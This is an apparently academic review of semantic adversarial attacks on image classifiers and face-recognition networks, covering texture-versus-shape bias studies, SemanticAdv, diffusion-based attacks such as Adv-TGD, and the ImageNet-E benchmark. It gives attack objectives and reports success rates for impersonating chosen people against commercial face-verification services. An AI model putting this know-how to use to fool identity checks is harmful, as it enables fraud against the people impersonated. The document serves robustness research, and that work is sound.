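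A network that could use only patches 9 pixels wide had the correct label among its top five answers 70.0% of the time on ordinary ImageNet. This fell to 10.0% when the network was trained and tested on stylised images. Small local patterns are therefore enough to classify many ordinary photographs, so training on them does little to make a network learn whole shapes.

The next table shows how training on stylised images affected ResNet-50. The corruption score combines errors under 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, so lower is better.

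| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The variety of the training images may matter as much as the use of shape, which Geirhos and colleagues credit for the improved robustness. The network trained only on stylised images had a shape bias of 81% but a slightly worse corruption score than the ordinary network, though its low accuracy on clean images probably explains part of this. The best score came from training on both stylised and ordinary images.

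### The 2025 challenge

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the cue-conflict experiment. First, the "textures" include colour and pieces of shape, such as the outlines of small bottles. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives the network more evidence for the texture category. Third, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape.

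They replaced the conflict with a test that weakens one kind of information at a time. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt overall shape. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. A filter smoothed textures while preserving strong edges, and greyscale conversion removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified pictures from a set of 800. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

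| Observer | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT (trained on images with text) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy without fine texture but lost nearly three quarters of it when Burgert and colleagues broke up local shapes. They conclude that networks like this rely mainly on local shape. When they analysed ImageNet's 1,000 classes separately, 88% depended more on local shape than on texture. The classes least dependent on local shape included zebra, corn and stone wall.

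This comparison is fair only if the shape and texture tests were about equally severe, and they probably were not. By the researchers' measures, a 6-by-6 shuffle left 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter, at almost the same setting, left 52% of the texture. Shuffling also creates false edges between tiles, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

### Replies to the challenge

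Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They described each picture with a fixed set of measurements that does not come from a neural network. They then calculated $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their damage index is

$$\text{SDI} = 1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

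If $J$ falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the index is 0.25. At similar values of this index, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy when blurring removed texture than when a distortion disrupted shape, which is the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

The reversal does not settle the dispute, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the shape test. They bent the picture smoothly instead of shuffling tiles. Bending avoids false edges but may leave local shapes easier to recognise. Their blur also damaged outlines, reducing one measure of shape to 57% of its original value. They would need to compare shuffled pictures on the same index to separate the effect of the new scale from that of the new distortion.

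Kim and colleagues instead used 6,000 pictures that each show a shape or a texture without the other. They scored a network by how high it ranked the correct label, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth. Texture's share of a ResNet-50's score was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. This supports the view that the network's preference for texture is weak. But the shapes came from categories such as clocks and the textures from categories such as strawberries, so the test measures how well a network recognises each cue, not which one it follows when they disagree.

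The cue-conflict and suppression results can both be right. A network may need local shape to classify ordinary photographs and still classify by texture when the two conflict. An attack that gives a car the texture of a leopard creates this conflict because it keeps most of the car's shape. The cue-conflict result is therefore more relevant to texture attacks, despite the faults in the experiment's pictures and scoring.

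### Transformers and vision-language models

In the suppression tests by Burgert and colleagues, an ordinary vision transformer had a profile similar to that of a ResNet-50 with modern training. Part of the apparent difference between transformers and older convolutional networks may therefore come from training. Jiang and colleagues found that five transformers kept an average of 83.6% of their accuracy under blur, compared with 68.3% for five convolutional networks, but they did not hold the training method constant.

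Other recent work finds that transformers use shape. According to *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), several models could still separate objects from their backgrounds when the textures were random. Kim and colleagues tested versions of OpenCLIP, which learns from images with text, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and found a clear preference for shape in all of them. On the cue-conflict pictures, only one of the three OpenCLIP models showed a statistically significant preference.

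Most of the vision-language models that Gavrikov and colleagues tested had a shape bias between 53% and 74% on the multiple-choice questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision scored 64.1% and GPT-4V 47.9%. These models classify by shape much more often than an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 does, but much less often than people do. They date from 2023 and early 2024, so current models may score differently.

A vision-language model's shape bias also depends partly on its instructions. By changing only the prompt, Gavrikov and colleagues moved InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often it identified either the shape or the texture. People's shape bias similarly fell from 96% to about 70% when researchers told them to go by texture. Language can also affect shape bias during training. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), models trained with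 guidance from language relied more on shape than standard ones did.

A model with a high shape bias may still fail to recognise overall shape. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested models on scenes arranged to form a larger hidden shape. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images identified the hidden shape 14.3% of the time, GPT-4o 15.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2%. The researchers' own network, trained on images that imitate how human sight develops, reached 36.2%.

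### Predictions for texture, colour and attribute attacks

Texture bias explains only part of tAdv's success. If it were the full explanation, adding a leopard's texture to a car would be enough to make a network classify the car as a leopard. In the tests of tAdv without its classification loss, this worked for only a minority of photographs.

Whether reliance on texture could explain colour attacks depends on whether "texture" includes colour. If it means only the pattern of light and dark, cAdv and ColorFool mostly leave it intact, and a network that relies on texture should be hard to fool by recolouring. If it includes colour, as it does in the cue-conflict pictures, recolouring should fool texture-biased networks. Training on stylised images should then make networks harder to fool this way, because it makes both texture and colour unreliable cues.

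Kihara and colleagues' hue-rotation results do not support the texture explanation, because their network trained partly on stylised images did hardly any better than the standard one. A simpler explanation is that classifiers associate certain colours with particular classes, as cAdv's designers found. A network can rely more on shape than on texture and still associate green with golf carts.

The importance of colour also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that greyscale conversion greatly reduced accuracy on most of their medical image sets but had little effect on ordinary photographs. Recolouring might therefore cause more errors in medical classifiers, whatever their shape bias. It might also change the correct diagnosis, in which case the recoloured image would not be a semantic adversarial example.

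Texture bias does not lead to a single prediction about attribute attacks, because different attributes change different properties of the image. Adding glasses to a face changes both its shapes and its surface, while changing hair colour alters neither the outline nor, in the narrow sense, the texture. Either edit could cause an error if the classifier has learned to use the attribute as a spurious feature.

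### The hue-shift paper's assumption about shape

Hosseini and Poovendran began from almost the opposite assumption in their 2018 paper on the hue-shift attack. They cited evidence that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards shape, as people are, and they expected a good model to recognise recoloured objects.

*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Ritter and colleagues, tested whether an ImageNet network's features favour shape or colour. A simple classifier used those features to match a test object to one of two others, one with the same shape and one with the same colour. It chose the object with the same shape 68% of the time on one set of images and 97% on another. The test compared shape with colour, so the result does not conflict with the finding that networks prefer texture to shape. The result also does not show that networks ignore colour, and the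 hue-shift attack succeeds if just one recolouring causes an error.

A month earlier, Hosseini and Poovendran had published *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) with two colleagues. They tested networks on photographic negatives, which keep every outline. One network's accuracy fell from 79.7% on ordinary pictures to 38.7% on negatives, while a network trained on both scored 78.5% on negatives. They concluded that convolutional networks have no built-in shape bias. This suggests that training largely determines whether a network withstands such changes.

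### Whether shape-biased models resist attacks better

Lu and colleagues report the most favourable evidence for this explanation. They trained networks on pictures that began blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless, then gradually became clearer, to imitate how human sight develops from birth to age 25. On one large dataset, a version of this training designed to balance shape bias and accuracy raised shape bias from 34% to 83%. Under the PGD pixel attack at its strongest setting, this type of training raised accuracy from 11% to 39%.

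These tests used pixel attacks and random noise, not recolouring or texture transfer. Limiting contrast during training, which removes faint patterns from the pictures, contributed most to both shape bias and robustness. The network may also have improved because it responds less to the faint patterns that a pixel attack adds, rather than because it relies more on shape.

Other studies separate shape bias from robustness more clearly. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), Mummadi and colleagues trained networks on drawings of edges, which increased shape bias but did not consistently improve performance on corrupted images. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that models with more shape bias were usually more robust to changes of style but less robust to noise. Recolouring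 is more like a change of style than like noise, so models with more shape bias could be somewhat more resistant to it, but the paper does not treat shape bias as the cause.

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that adversarial training increases shape bias. Yet models adversarially trained under L∞ did badly under both the hue-shift attack and Kihara and colleagues' rotations, which suggests that shape bias does not protect against recolouring.

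This counts against the texture explanation only if adversarially trained networks use shape more. The 2020 paper found that individual units in these networks were neither strongly shape-biased nor strongly texture-biased, and that smoother filters helped the networks block pixel noise. Kim and colleagues tested 12 such networks and found a stronger preference for shape on the cue-conflict pictures, but no significant change on pictures of their own. The networks may therefore score higher because they use fine texture less, not because they recognise shape better.

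Kihara and colleagues came closest to testing this directly for colour. They compared how often models followed shape with how well they withstood hue rotation, but they used fixed rotations and did not search for the worst one. A more direct test would run the hue-shift attack, and tAdv without its classification loss, on three ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ordinary images, one on stylised images and one on both. It would count only pictures that all three networks labelled correctly before the attack. If texture bias causes the errors, the network trained only on stylised images should make the fewest.

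## Editing face attributes with a conditional generator

A conditional generator can redraw a portrait with blond hair, glasses or a smile. SemanticAdv uses such edits to make a face-recognition network mistake one person for another. The new hair colour by itself explains very little of the attack's success. *SemanticAdv* reports that the attack succeeded in only 0.08% of cases when it could adjust only the strength of an attribute, such as how blond the hair was, but in up to 100% when it could adjust the generator's internal features position by position.

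### How a network matches two faces

Face verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A network converts each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training brings embeddings of the same person close together and moves those of different people apart. The system accepts two photographs as a match if the distance $\Phi$ between their embeddings is below a threshold $\kappa$.

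With a higher threshold, the system recognises more genuine matches but also accepts more strangers. The threshold is usually chosen by its false-positive rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts. For the ResNet-101 network that Qiu and colleagues used in most of their tests, a threshold of 1.24 gives one false match per 1,000 such pairs, and 0.60 gives one per 10,000.

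In SemanticAdv's impersonation attack, the attacker alters a photograph of one person, say Anna, so that the system matches it with a photograph of another, Beth. The correct label is Anna's identity, so the altered photograph is a semantic adversarial example only if people still recognise Anna. If the edit makes her look like Beth, the match is reasonable.

### Blending two versions of a portrait

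SemanticAdv uses StarGAN, a generator that takes a portrait and a list of attributes and redraws the portrait to match. Qiu and colleagues trained it on CelebA, a large set of celebrity portraits with attribute labels. They chose 17 attributes they considered unrelated to identity, mostly expressions and hair colours, and attacked portraits of 1,280 people. The attack edits one attribute at a time, so it makes 17 versions of each portrait.

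Suppose Anna has black hair and the attacker picks "blond". The simplest attack mixes her original attribute list $c$ with the new list $c_{\text{new}}$:

$$c^* = \alpha c + (1-\alpha)\,c_{\text{new}}$$

The attacker controls a single number, $\alpha$. A value of 1 keeps the hair black, 0 makes it blond, and values in between give intermediate shades.

SemanticAdv instead blends feature maps inside the generator. StarGAN's encoder $E$ turns a portrait and an attribute list into feature maps, and its decoder $D$ turns these back into a picture. The attack runs the encoder once with each attribute list and combines the results:

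$$x^* = D\big(\beta \odot E(x,c) + (1-\beta)\odot E(x,c_{\text{new}})\big)$$

Here $\beta$ holds a separate number between 0 and 1 for every feature at every position, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If a feature has the value 2 in the black-haired version and 6 in the blond one, a $\beta$ of 0.75 gives 3. The attack uses the recognition network's gradients to find the $\beta$ that minimises

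$$\max\big(\kappa,\ \Phi(x^*, x_{\text{Beth}})\big) + \lambda \sum_{h,w}\Big(\|\beta_{h+1,w}-\beta_{h,w}\|_2^2 + \|\beta_{h,w+1}-\beta_{h,w}\|_2^2\Big).$$

The first term falls as the altered portrait gets closer to Beth's, and stops falling once the distance reaches the threshold. The second term, the plausibility constraint, penalises blends that differ between neighbouring positions, which favours smooth patches over speckle. The attack does not limit how much a pixel may change.

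StarGAN does not reproduce a portrait perfectly even when no attribute changes. Qiu and colleagues therefore adjust the input portrait until the generator's output closely matches the real photograph before starting the attack.

### The attribute or the added freedom

The simple attack's 0.08% success rate on the ResNet-101 is one portrait in 1,280. On three other networks, the rate was 0.16% to 0.31%. Qiu and colleagues also tested the portraits with each attribute fully changed and no blending. When they counted the best of the 17 edits for each person, the four success rates were the same. Searching for the right strength of an attribute therefore did not improve on fully changing it.

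Blending feature maps succeeded 99.4% to 100% of the time on the ResNet-101, depending on the layer. At the stricter threshold, the best layer reached 99.5%. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater freedom of the feature maps, and the size of $\beta$ supports this explanation. In the standard StarGAN design, a portrait of 112 by 112 pixels produces 256 feature maps of 28 by 28 positions at the layer they chose, so the attacker can adjust about 200,000 numbers, over five times the number of pixel values in the portrait.

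The smoothness penalty only partly limits this freedom, because it compares neighbouring positions but not different features at the same position. The attack can blend each of the 256 features in a different proportion without any penalty, as long as each feature's proportion is the same across the whole picture.

Impersonation requires Anna's portrait to match one particular stranger, which a change of hair colour will rarely achieve, so these results do not show that face recognition ignores hair colour or glasses. The same change might more easily stop the system from recognising Anna, which researchers call dodging. SemanticAdv was not tested on dodging, but *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) covers both goals. It introduces an attack that predicts which attributes affect the match most and changes those first, and reports that this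 choice is vital to the attack's success.

*Adv-Attribute* (2022) also selects attributes by their effect on the network, but adds noise to the generator's internal code for each selected attribute. Like SemanticAdv, it lets the attacker adjust much more than the strength of a nameable property.

### Differences between attributes

At the looser threshold, SemanticAdv succeeded almost every time with any of the 17 attributes. At the stricter one, edits to "mouth slightly open" and "arched eyebrows" succeeded less than half the time, while the success rates for "pale skin" and "eyeglasses" fell much less. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the networks are more robust to changes in local shape than to changes in colour.

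The size of the edited area could also explain this. Making skin paler changes features across the whole face, so the attack has more differences to blend between the two versions. Opening the mouth changes a much smaller area. Glasses are also a local shape change, but they worked well, perhaps because they cover the eyes. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing colour and shape edits that change equally large parts of the face.

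The average success rate over all attributes also depended on how the network was trained. At the stricter threshold, it was 76.6% for the ResNet-101 described above and 91.1% for a second ResNet-101 trained with a different loss function. The second network was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs.

### Attacks on commercial services

Qiu and colleagues then submitted portraits made with their own ResNet-101 to three commercial services, which they had not queried when designing the attack. The table gives the percentage of portraits that each service matched with the intended stranger. The Face++ and AliYun figures use a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, and the Azure figures use a confidence score of 0.5. M-DI²-FGSM is a pixel attack designed to transfer between networks.

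| Portraits | Face++ | AliYun | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Attribute edit only | 4.21 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| C&W | 37.24 | 18.00 | 3.09 |
| Attribute edit, then C&W | 47.45 | 20.00 | 5.56 |
| M-DI²-FGSM | 56.12 | 30.00 | 12.04 |
| SemanticAdv | 67.69 | 36.50 | 15.63 |

The attribute edit seems to help. Adding it before C&W raised the success rate on Face++ by about 10 percentage points, and blending features instead of changing pixels raised it by another 20. But the tests were small. All the AliYun percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 portraits, so SemanticAdv's lead over M-DI²-FGSM on that service is about 13 portraits and could be due to chance.

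Transfer also needed a much closer match than the threshold requires. Qiu and colleagues reached a 67.69% success rate on Face++ by continuing the attack until the distance on their own network was 0.30. Portraits that only reached a distance of 1.24 succeeded 20.00% of the time.

### Whether viewers still see the same person

Qiu and colleagues showed 77 people an original portrait and an altered one for two seconds and asked which looked more reasonable. In 2,620 answers, people chose the altered portrait over the original 39.14% of the time when it came from SemanticAdv and 30.27% when it came from C&W, both at a distance of 0.30. For SemanticAdv portraits that stopped at a distance of 1.24, the figure was 45.42%.

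Under the same assumption about guessing as for cAdv, people spotted the edit in about 22% of trials for the SemanticAdv portraits that best fooled Face++ and about 9% for the weaker ones. For C&W, they spotted it in about 39%.

The question did not mention identity. A portrait can look reasonable but no longer resemble Anna, especially since the attack rewards similarity to Beth. A better test would show people the altered portrait next to other photographs of Anna and Beth and ask which woman it shows.

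Another attack in the same paper, on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, clearly preserves the content. After the attack inserted a car beside a pedestrian, the network overlooked the pedestrian, who was still plainly visible.

### SemanticAdv against defences

Blurring, JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels all stopped SemanticAdv less often than they stopped C&W. Qiu and colleagues also tried a detector that checks whether a network's decision relies on recognisable facial attributes. With a false-alarm rate of 10% on ordinary portraits, it caught 8% of SemanticAdv's portraits and 12% of C&W's, which is about as well as flagging portraits at random would have done.

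The test of adversarial training used a simpler task, in which a ResNet-50 had to identify ten people. The training attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 steps. The adversarially trained network correctly identified 86.7% of the original portraits, 46.7% under PGD and 10% under SemanticAdv. A network without this training scored 93.3% on the original portraits and 0% under SemanticAdv.

These percentages fit a test set of only about 30 portraits, so the scores would be 14 out of 30 under PGD and 3 out of 30 under SemanticAdv. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but the exact figures could change a lot in a bigger test. PGD was also held to the pixel limit of 8 steps used in training, while SemanticAdv had no such limit. The result matches those for large colour and texture changes, but it does not show whether the network was vulnerable to the attributes themselves.

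### Optimising the attribute values directly

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, gave the attacker only the attribute values to adjust, and had far more success than Qiu and colleagues did with the same restriction. Their target was a network that labels faces male or female. For an edited portrait $G(x,a)$ with attribute values $a$, the attack minimises the lead of the original label $i$ over the other label $t$:

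$$\min_a\ \max\big(0,\ f_i(G(x,a)) - f_t(G(x,a))\big)$$

The paper prints the difference with the opposite sign, which would reward correct answers. Joshi and colleagues attacked 500 CelebA portraits using two types of generator, Fader Networks and AttGAN. The classifier was 99.7% accurate on the test set before the attack. The table compares the attack with trying ten random edits of each portrait and keeping the one that was worst for the classifier.

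| Generator | Attributes | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader | Glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader | Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Fader | Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader | Glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Fader | Glasses, age, smile | 3.0% | 87.0% |
| Three Faders in a row | Glasses, age, nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
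| Three Faders in a row | Age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0% | 93.0% |
| AttGAN | Five attributes | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN | Six attributes | 39.4% | 40.4% |

The attack's goal probably explains much of the difference from SemanticAdv. Joshi and colleagues only had to switch a portrait's label from one of two options to the other, which is much easier than matching the portrait with one chosen stranger. They also let the Fader attribute values range from −3 to 3, whereas Qiu and colleagues kept each value between its original and edited setting.

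This attack is better evidence that visible attributes can cause errors, because an attacker who controls only one to six numbers has little ability to add a hidden pixel pattern. But the edit may also change the property the network is supposed to recognise. If large noses are more common among the men in the training portraits, a generator may make a woman's whole face more masculine when it enlarges her nose. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that attributes are hard to separate. One of the attributes they used with AttGAN was a moustache, which could change a person's answer too. They did not ask people to label the edited faces, so some of the errors may be reasonable answers.

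The original label is more likely to remain correct in the driving scenes, because changing the time of day doesn't change whether an object is a car. Some of these edits made a network label cars as traffic signs or trucks, but the paper gives only examples.

Joshi and colleagues also compared their attack with pixel attacks, which they limited to the largest pixel change their own attack had made. Their three-attribute attack reduced accuracy to 1%, compared with 0% for C&W and 26.2% for PGD. But the limit was 1.74 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 87% of the full range. PGD could have replaced most of the picture, so its failure on a quarter of the portraits suggests that it was badly tuned rather than that attribute edits work better.

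### Whether more attributes make a stronger attack

The Fader results suggest that editing more attributes makes the attack stronger. Editing three attributes with one generator reduced accuracy to at most 3%, while editing a single attribute reduced it to between 14% and 52%. A second network, which labelled faces as young or old, was 48% to 70% accurate under single-attribute attacks and 7% to 28% accurate under three-attribute attacks.

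The results from the other generators complicate this. Using three Fader Networks in sequence reduced accuracy to 18%, but changing nose shape alone, which one of the three could do, reduced it to 14%. The attack using five AttGAN attributes did much worse than ten random edits. In both cases, the search must have missed edits that would have worked. AttGAN's attribute values were also limited to between −1 and 1, so the generators differed in more than the number of attributes.

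Joshi and colleagues proved a bound for a much simpler case. Two classes of data form round clouds centred on $\theta$ and $-\theta$, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a linear classifier with unit weight vector $w$ separates them. The attacker can move a point only along $k$ fixed directions, the columns of a matrix $U$, and can change no coordinate by more than $\varepsilon$. The share of points that the attacker can get misclassified is at most

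$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(m-ka)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad m=\langle w,\theta\rangle, \quad a=\|U\|_{\infty,1}\,\|w^{\top}U\|_{\infty}\,\varepsilon,$$

as long as $m \ge ka$. Here $m$ is the distance from the centre of a class to the boundary, and $a$ depends on the permitted directions and the size limit. With $m=3$, $\sigma=1$ and $a=0.2$, the bound is 2% for one direction, 14% for five and 61% for ten. In practice, $a$ may also change when the attacker gains a direction.

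A higher upper bound allows for more errors but does not prove that they happen. In an experiment with small synthetic images of digits, accuracy fell as Joshi and colleagues let the attacker change the images in more directions. It fell less when they made the permitted changes less linear, which surprised them. Real generators are highly nonlinear, so the bound gives little information about how many errors a given set of facial attributes can cause.

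### Editing faces from a written description

StarGAN can change only the attributes in its training labels. Newer attacks remove this restriction by using text to specify the edit. *Instruct2Attack* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives a diffusion model an image and a free-form instruction, then searches for an internal code that fools the target network. *Transferable Adversarial Face Attack with Text Controlled Attribute* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses text to control StyleGAN, a different type of generator, and applies the method to impersonation.

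*Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) reports one of the highest success rates so far. The attack starts with photographs of Anna and Beth. LLaVA, a vision-language model, describes Beth's face in a sentence such as "a woman with fair skin, brown eyes, arched eyebrows". The attack then trains a small add-on to the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 65 steps, for this pair alone. A mask limits the changes to Anna's face, and the attack blends the result back into her original photograph.

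The attack trains the add-on against three recognition networks, and Ahmadieh and Karimian test the portraits on a fourth. Two of its losses compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is higher for more similar faces. With $e_k(\cdot)$ as the embedding from network $k$, they are

$$L_{\text{id}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\big[\tau_k+\Delta-\cos(e_k(\hat{x}),e_k(x_{\text{Beth}}))\big]_+, \qquad L_{\text{src}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\big[\cos(e_k(\hat{x}),e_k(x_{\text{Anna}}))-m\big]_+,$$

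where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The first loss pushes the altered portrait $\hat{x}$ past each network's threshold $\tau_k$ for matching Beth, with a safety margin $\Delta$. The second penalises any similarity to Anna above a small allowance $m$.

The average success rate over four recognition networks and two sets of portraits was 85.9%, compared with 60.8% for Li and colleagues' attack and 82.9% for DiffAIM, a 2025 attack based on diffusion. The rate was above 88% on three of the networks and 63.4% on the fourth, FaceNet. These figures are not comparable with SemanticAdv's, because Ahmadieh and Karimian set the threshold to allow one false match in 100, ten times the rate allowed by Qiu and colleagues' looser setting. Even unaltered portraits matched the intended stranger 4.3% of the time.

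The written description contributes little to the attack's success. In a test on one network, removing the loss that compares the face with the text lowered the success rate only from 91.0% to 87.8%. Removing the penalty for similarity to Anna lowered it more, to 84.6%. As with SemanticAdv, most of the success comes from optimising the generator against recognition networks.

Anna's identity is even less certain to survive here. The attack works from a description of Beth and penalises similarity to Anna, and Ahmadieh and Karimian describe the jawline, eye shape and skin texture gradually changing to match the target's. A portrait that looks this much like Beth may be closer to a face swap than an adversarial example.

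They report high similarity scores with the original photograph, but these scores compare pixels and local structure, and much of the picture is unedited background. They did not test whether people still recognise Anna. *Zero-shot Face Editing via ID-Attribute Decoupled Inversion* (2025), which is about ordinary photo editing, warns that general text-guided methods do not account for the features that identify a face.

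Ahmadieh and Karimian also apply the method to ImageNet photographs, using a description of the wrong class, such as "A photo of a Golden Retriever". The edited images they show keep the object's layout but add features of the target class, which puts the original label in doubt for the same reason.

### Keeping the object but changing the scene

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, try to preserve one particular object, such as a certain corgi, while changing its pose, viewpoint or background. They start with a few photographs of the corgi. GPT-4o writes prompts that place it in varied scenes, and an image generator produces 30 more pictures. A diffusion model then learns from the enlarged set what pictures of this corgi look like. The attack draws new pictures from

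$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid t)\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid C).$$

The factor $p_{\text{dis}}$ is high for believable pictures of the corgi $C$, and $p_{\text{vic}}$ is high for pictures that the classifier gives the wrong label $t$. A picture is likely to appear only if both are high. Text widens the range of training pictures but does not direct the attack.

Across 26 objects with 30 target labels each, the attack made a ResNet-50 give the chosen label 97.8% of the time. DiffAttack succeeded 84.2% of the time, and Natural Color Fool, which was not designed for targeted attacks, 1.2%. Zhang and colleagues generated ten pictures for each attack and kept one. Among the pictures to which the classifier gave the target label, they tried keeping either the least or the most confidently misclassified.

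| Picture kept | Similarity to the original, rated by people | Target label in DenseNet-161's top five |
|---|---|---|
| Least confident error | 0.97 | 3.9% |
| Most confident error | 0.88 | 11.5% |

The pictures that transferred better were less similar to the original object, but people still rated both sets above DiffAttack's pictures (0.76) and Natural Color Fool's (0.19). Natural Color Fool scored highest on CLIP, an automated measure of similarity.

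There was little evidence that adversarial training added protection. The more aggressive selection put the target label in the top five 4.0% of the time for an ordinary EfficientNet-B7 and 6.4% of the time for an adversarially trained one. Both rates are very low, so the main obstacle to the attack was transfer between networks.

*VENOM* (2025) creates the whole picture from random noise, guided by a text prompt and a target label. Because there is no original photograph to compare it with, the prompt has to define the correct class, and a person has to check that the picture shows it.

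In all these diffusion attacks, the optimiser can still add a signal that words can't describe. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) avoids this by letting the attacker change only the prompt. A genetic algorithm searches for prompts that make a text-to-image model produce misclassified pictures. It repeatedly changes and recombines prompts, keeping the most successful ones. The search needs no gradients, and CLIP checks that the pictures still fit the intended class.

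Words such as "foggy", "humid" and "stretching" often led to errors, including with other image generators and classifiers. The same properties also caused errors on real photographs. These results are much stronger evidence than SemanticAdv's that a nameable property can itself fool a classifier, although heavy fog may also make an object harder for people to recognise.

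## Editing attributes to find what a model relies on

SemanticAdv searches for a blend of attributes that fools a particular network. To find out what a classifier relies on, researchers instead change one property of the photographs, such as the background, and measure how far accuracy falls. They don't tune the change to any model, so an error is more likely to come from the property itself than from a hidden pixel pattern.

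This reasoning holds only if the edit changes just the intended attribute and the object's original label is still correct. Image editors often break both conditions, so both need to be checked before a fall in accuracy counts as evidence that the model relies on that attribute.

### Backgrounds, sizes and positions in ImageNet-E

*ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contains 11 altered versions of each of 4,352 ImageNet photographs, covering 373 animal classes. It excludes people because the editing tool drew them badly.

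The editor is a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise in small steps. To change a background, Li and colleagues add noise to the photograph and let the model remove it over 50 steps. At each step, the program steers the background towards a higher or lower complexity score and puts the original animal back, using an outline from an existing dataset. The score is

$$L_c = \sum |A(F(x))|,$$

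where $F$ breaks the picture down into coarse and fine wave patterns and $A$ gives the strength of each. To change an animal's size, position or direction, the program erases it, fills the hole, pastes in the transformed animal and uses the diffusion model to blend the result.

The table gives each model's accuracy on the original photographs and how many percentage points it lost after each edit. ConvNeXt-B is a newer convolutional network. CLIP had no extra training on ImageNet.

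| Images | ResNet-50 | L2-trained ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (accuracy) | 92.69 | 81.96 | 96.42 | 80.01 |
| Reconstruction, no edit | 1.97 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 4.88 |
| Simpler background | 7.30 | 4.75 | 3.75 | 11.56 |
| More complex background | 13.35 | 13.62 | 4.86 | 15.28 |
| Background from a random photograph | 13.34 | 15.25 | 6.04 | 20.09 |
| Background optimised to cause errors | 29.92 | 37.87 | 16.49 | 36.14 |
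| Animal fills 10% of the picture | 7.25 | 9.62 | 2.25 | 12.67 |
| Animal fills 5% | 21.26 | 25.51 | 9.47 | 25.31 |
| Animal fills 5%, random position | 26.46 | 32.51 | 12.40 | 28.87 |
| Random direction | 25.12 | 31.96 | 13.01 | 21.57 |

One of the background edits is an attack, because the program guides it with a classifier's errors instead of the complexity score. It lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by more than twice as many points as the ordinary complex background did, so it is a poor measure of how a typical change of background affects the model.

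The position figures also include the effect of size, because Li and colleagues shrank the animals to 5% of the picture before moving them. Moving them accounted for only about 5 of the 26 percentage points of accuracy that ResNet-50 lost.

Training on stylised images did not help overall. A ResNet-50 trained this way lost an average of 16.98 points over the ten edits, compared with 15.72 for the ordinary one.

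### Why the reconstruction matters

A reconstruction passes a photograph through the editor without asking for a change. If $a_o$, $a_r$ and $a_e$ are a model's accuracy on the original, reconstructed and edited images, the total drop has two parts:

$$a_o-a_e = (a_o-a_r) + (a_r-a_e).$$

Artifacts left by the editing tool cause the first part, and the requested change should cause the second. The next table gives the same breakdown for the more complex backgrounds.

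| | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals | 92.69 | 80.01 |
| Accuracy on reconstructions | 90.72 | 75.13 |
| Accuracy with complex backgrounds | 79.34 | 64.73 |
| Total drop | 13.35 | 15.28 |
| Drop from reconstruction to edit | 11.38 | 10.40 |

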